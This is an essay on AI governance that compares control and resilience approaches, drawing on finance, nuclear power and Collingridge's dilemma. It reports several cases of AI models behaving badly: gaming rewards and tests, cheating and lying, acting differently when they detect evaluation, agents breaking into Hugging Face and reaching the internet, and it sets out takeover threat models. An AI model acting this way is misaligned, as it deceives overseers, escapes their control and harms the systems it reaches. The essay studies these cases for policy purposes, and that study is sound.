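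On 31 August the FSB (2026) published a letter to G20 finance ministers from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. Bailey called for resilience among critical technology suppliers, and for financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Seers reports in *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* that Bailey also said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

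In a stress test for AI, a supervisor could ask every bank what it would do if the largest model provider were unavailable for three days, then combine the answers to see whether the banks all rely on the same substitute. Extra capital, the usual remedy in finance, could cover the losses but would not restore the service, so the supervisor would have to require tested substitutes or reserved capacity instead.

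### Which functions transfer

| Function | Does it transfer to AI? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accident investigation | Yes | A legal right to records from every company involved |
| Confidential reporting | Yes | Protection from employers as well as regulators |
| Surviving the loss of one supplier | Yes, for each essential use | Tested substitutes and joint drills |
| Stress tests | For outages and partly for cyberattacks | Data on who depends on whom |
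| Extra duties for systemic suppliers | Yes | Authority over companies outside the regulated industry |
| Peer review | Partly | A reason for rivals to open their doors |
| Certification to a numerical failure rate | Not yet for general-purpose models | An agreed way to calculate how often they fail |

Rapid change causes the most difficulty for certification. A certified aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, which makes an audit before release "a moving target", as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts it. NERC's first standards became binding almost four years after the blackout. If an AI standard took as long, any technical method in it might be obsolete by then, so it would need to specify results, such as how quickly a service must recover.

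Certification also requires agreement about how a product fails. Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of parts to estimate the risk of a larger failure because they know what each part does. Nobody can yet break a large model down into parts they understand this well, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness. Investigators need this agreement less because they start from an accident that has already happened. Outages are also simple enough to plan for without a theory of how models make mistakes.

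The same model may help a child with homework and a nurse with drug doses, so a single standard would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Setting duties for each use avoids this problem. For example, a health authority can decide which hospital tasks must continue during an outage without assessing the model's other uses.

INPO could enrol every American nuclear operator because running a reactor requires a site and a licence. Open-weight models can be downloaded, and a similar association of leading AI developers would have no authority over the many people who run them. But copying also gives AI users an advantage that power engineers lack. A hospital can keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup that no supplier or foreign government could switch off. The FSB also notes that such models can reduce dependence on particular providers.

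The last difference is that an AI system might behave strategically. Unlike an electrical transformer, a model may perform better when it recognises that it is being tested. Finance offers the closest precedent, because banks have good reasons to look healthier than they are. Supervisors therefore vary their stress-test scenarios from year to year and compare banks' estimates with their own. Similar precautions would help with AI, but bank supervisors can also demand accounts and question managers under threat of punishment. Those powers would not reveal how a model would behave once it was sure that nobody was testing it.

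## Is resilience a better goal than control?

Aviation, nuclear power and electricity acquired many of their safety institutions after disasters, when the technologies were already widely used. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this keeps happening. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive.

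Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but change is difficult because too many other things depend on cars.

Collingridge had little hope that better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. For example, a bank can easily correct a decision to give an AI agent 1% of its payments if it keeps its old system running, but not if it scraps that system and dismisses the staff who ran it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), note that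 he also recommended keeping alternatives available, making systems tolerant of error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility. Croy would settle for ensuring that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

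People who want more control over AI and people who want more resilience can both cite Collingridge in support, because mistakes are easier to correct with an off-switch or in a society that can absorb them. The two groups disagree mainly about which mistakes people could still correct.

### The case for control

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Developers would have to show that they could control such a system before building it, whereas regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous before banning it. The statement does not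 specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would establish that a consensus existed.

Paul Christiano made a much fuller argument in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US agency now called CAISI, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

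Christiano argues that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and that models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, so these faults could persist in far more capable systems. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about even.

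In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that it would be risky to stop AI development only when the danger is close, because developers' security is weak. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. He also doubts that today's risk assessments would reveal a problem in time. He would therefore probably slow down now, while developers and governments build the security and institutions that would let them stop later.

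The early steps of this argument have better evidence than the last one. Models do cheat, and agents have broken into real systems, but in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harm from such incidents as "very small-scale". The harm would become irreversible only if the same behaviour appeared in much more powerful systems, and that is a forecast.

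### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to change society as electricity or the internet did, gradually and with people in charge. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models.

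One objection to control is that prevention is unreliable. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling. Safeguards inside a model are also unreliable because the model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or any AI model wrote them.

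Central control also creates single points of failure. If society's main protection is that only three companies have a dangerous capability, one theft could end that protection. If thousands of products rely on those companies' models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The companies and the officials who license them would also gain a great deal of power. Only the companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires.

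In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The unpublished order that took Fable 5 offline a month later had all three features.

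The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is a fair warning against controlling a technology too early. It also shows that a country with working courts can correct excessive control, which slightly weakens the claim that control is a trap.

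Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge weaknesses in their position. Resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. Even measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. They also accept that briefly restricting access to a model can give defenders a head start.

Their treatment of misalignment is less convincing. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a dangerous system would fail early. But OpenAI's agents attacked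 Hugging Face during a security evaluation, before any customer had adopted them for that kind of work, and gradual adoption gives little protection against what a model does inside the company that is building it.

Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whether they or Christiano are right. The two sides conflict over measures such as releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and would pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models because nobody can recall them after release. By Collingridge's standards, open release helps avoid dependence on a few large units but makes mistakes hard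 to correct.

### How resilient is a society?

A government that chooses resilience needs some way to tell whether it has any. In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues proposed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) and tried it out on Australia. It has three parts:

- **Vulnerability:** background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a particular risk.
- **Coping capacity:** the means to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in its immediate aftermath.
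- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures that make shocks less likely or less severe.

Suppose a country has 1,000 pharmacies, each filling 200 prescriptions a day, and 800 of them use the same software. Criminals use AI to find a flaw in it and disable it everywhere. Working on paper, each affected pharmacy can fill only 50 prescriptions a day, and the supplier takes six days to restore service. The number of unfilled prescriptions is

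800 × 150 × 6 = 720,000

The 800 pharmacies that share one supplier are a measure of vulnerability. The 50 prescriptions filled on paper and the six days to restore service are measures of coping capacity. If training doubled the number filled on paper and better backups halved the repair time, the number of unfilled prescriptions would fall to 240,000. Adaptive capacity would show in what the country did next, such as passing a rule that no supplier could serve more than 400 pharmacies. A second attack of the same kind would then leave 120,000 prescriptions unfilled, a sixth of the original number.

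An assessor could find each supplier's market share in sales records, but would need a drill to learn how many prescriptions staff can fill on paper. The total also counts insulin and skin cream equally, so a better measure would give urgent medicines more weight. A country that scored well on this measure might still be helpless against a different threat, such as a flood of fake medical advice.

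*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. It assesses how a company's decisions affect everyone else's ability to cope, using 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. A company adds to vulnerability if critical services depend on its agents or if the agents can do a lot without approval. It adds to coping capacity if customers can halt the agents, review their actions and repair the damage. Since the ability to halt an agent counts towards resilience here, resilience and control overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest.

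Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant excerpts. They found the best coverage where resilience also suits the company's product strategy, as with security products and identity controls for agents. Coverage was weaker on obligations to shut systems down in an emergency, remedies for people harmed, and incident disclosure.

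This profile is meant as an illustration, not a score. A company's publications may omit some of its practices and describe others it does not follow. Nobody has yet checked whether two assessors would reach the same results, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does, a good profile mainly shows that a company has written about the relevant subjects.

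The evidence for resilience measures is also thin. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) finds little concrete research on how well they work against AI risks. Its examples, such as offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, come from other kinds of emergency. Recovery in one sector may also depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work.

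Funding for resilience is small compared with spending on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers other causes as well as AI resilience. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to how widely the benefits spread. A pharmacy chain that pays for better backups also protects hospitals and insurers, which contribute nothing, so it will probably spend less than would be best for everyone.

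### Who should be able to stop AI?

At present, a very small group of people could slow the development of the most advanced AI. Tom Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who thinks it would take agreement among fewer than ten, including the heads of the leading developers and the leaders of a couple of countries. This makes a slowdown easier to arrange, but the same people could also stop AI for bad reasons, or stop only their rivals' AI.

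Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde of Anglia Ruskin University argue that debates about such powers confuse four questions, which they call the "Four As". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*, they are:

- **Action:** can people effectively control what a system does? Developers are best placed to ensure this.
- **Access:** who may obtain or use a dangerous capability? Regulators can decide and enforce this.
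- **Authority:** which decisions may people hand over to AI? This falls to the institutions that deploy it.
- **Allocation:** who receives the benefits, burdens and power? This is a matter for governments.

Solving one of these problems would leave the others unsolved. Prakash and van der Linde give the example of an AI agent for cybersecurity that passes its containment tests and stops when told to. Its operators can control it, but a criminal might still gain access, and someone must still decide whether it may act on critical infrastructure without human approval. Solving one problem can even worsen another. Limiting access to a powerful model reduces misuse but concentrates power among those who keep access. Prakash and van der Linde think the White House accord deals almost entirely with Action.

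Their proposal is a way to sort questions, and no institution has tested it. Still, it is useful for thinking about a national off-switch. Even a switch that worked perfectly would settle only the question of Action. Whoever held it would have power over every business that relied on AI, which is a question of Allocation. Letting an automatic monitor use the switch without asking anyone would raise a question of Authority.

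Four common safeguards would make a power to stop AI harder to abuse, though most of them would slow it down:

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | A single leader halts an opponent's systems | Officials need time to agree, and an absent one may delay an urgent order |
| Judicial review | Officials exceed their legal powers | Possibly days if a judge must approve first, but none if the judge reviews the order afterwards |
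| Time limits | A temporary halt becomes permanent | None at first, but officials must defend an extension while still investigating |
| Published reasons | Officials hide weak evidence or favouritism | Little, unless officials must wait to publish until a flaw is fixed before they can act |

The error rates of divided authority depend on the voting rule. Suppose three officials judge proposed halts independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the halt is justified. If all three must agree, they will approve only 0.1% of unjustified halts but block about 27% of justified ones. If any two are enough, both error rates are 2.8%, compared with 10% for one official acting alone. These rates hold only if the officials are independent. If a president can dismiss all three, they may all make the same mistake.

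A government could keep most of the speed by requiring more agreement the longer a halt lasts. For example, one duty officer could stop a system for 24 hours, two of three officials could extend the halt to 14 days, and only a court could extend it further. The court would see the evidence at once, and the public would see it after the developer had fixed the flaw. Under these rules, a judge would have examined the government's case against Fable 5 before its 19 days offline ended. The law would also have to prevent the duty officer from reissuing the 24-hour order on the same evidence.

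Rules for stopping private companies' AI would not restrain a government's own systems. A government that could halt everyone else's AI while freely using its own would gain power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US executive to get Congress's approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk settings. Getting approval would be slow, but deploying a new system is seldom as urgent as stopping a dangerous one.

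### Reversibility, warning and trust

Christiano and his critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, agree that no model or set of similar past events can give a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe, but they draw opposite conclusions. Suppose a permanent catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad for society as a delay. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is close to 50% will easily believe that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and because restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely.

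The choice therefore depends largely on whether society could recover from the worst harms. If it could, resilience is the better main goal, since it helps against failures nobody predicted and does not depend on stopping every dangerous model. Resilience cannot replace control if nobody would be left able to recover. Every AI incident so far has been recoverable, but this does not rule out an unrecoverable one, since the same would be true until the first one happened.

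The evidence also differs between fields. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor note, automatic tools for finding flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders now rely on them. In biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A pandemic could do permanent damage even if no AI escaped human control, so the case for restricting access is stronger in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. Concentrated power can also be hard to reverse. Governments gave up most of their limits on encryption, but the surveillance powers the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite kept expanding.

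The two sides also expect different amounts of warning. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that within six to 18 months people may face AI systems they could not defeat in an open conflict. He thinks AI achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that proving theorems is different from running a company or a power grid, and that employment figures still looked normal when they wrote in May. But they accept that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

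Incidents would provide better evidence on warning, particularly on whether monitors detect dangerous behaviour before it does damage and whether earlier tests had predicted it. The signs are mixed. OpenAI's monitor quickly detected the agent that reached the internet in September, but the earliest of Anthropic's testing incidents went unnoticed for months.

Having little warning would be a problem for resilience as well as for control. Open-weight models may match today's most capable closed ones within a year, whereas *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI. Even a deliberate slowdown might feel fast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a plan that aims to keep the transition reversible. Under that plan, only 8% of Americans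 would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Opinion divides less neatly over trust in the people who would hold the controls. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, which made resilience a research priority, but he told Liron Shapira that he supports a pause. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, wants both an off-switch and a balance of power that leaves no single actor in charge.

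The companies' record gives reasons for doubt. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI with pausing its largest training run when its Astra model proved very good at hacking. But OpenAI later released Astra even after outside testers found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told the company they could not say whether it was safe. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

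The US government showed in June that it would stop a model, but not that it would explain why. The best evidence that someone could be trusted with more of this power would be a record of publishing their reasons and giving orders that went against their own interests. But distrust of governments is not a complete argument for resilience, because governments would also have to pay for much of it. A government that can't be trusted to use an off-switch fairly may also be unfair in deciding which hospitals get help with their backups.
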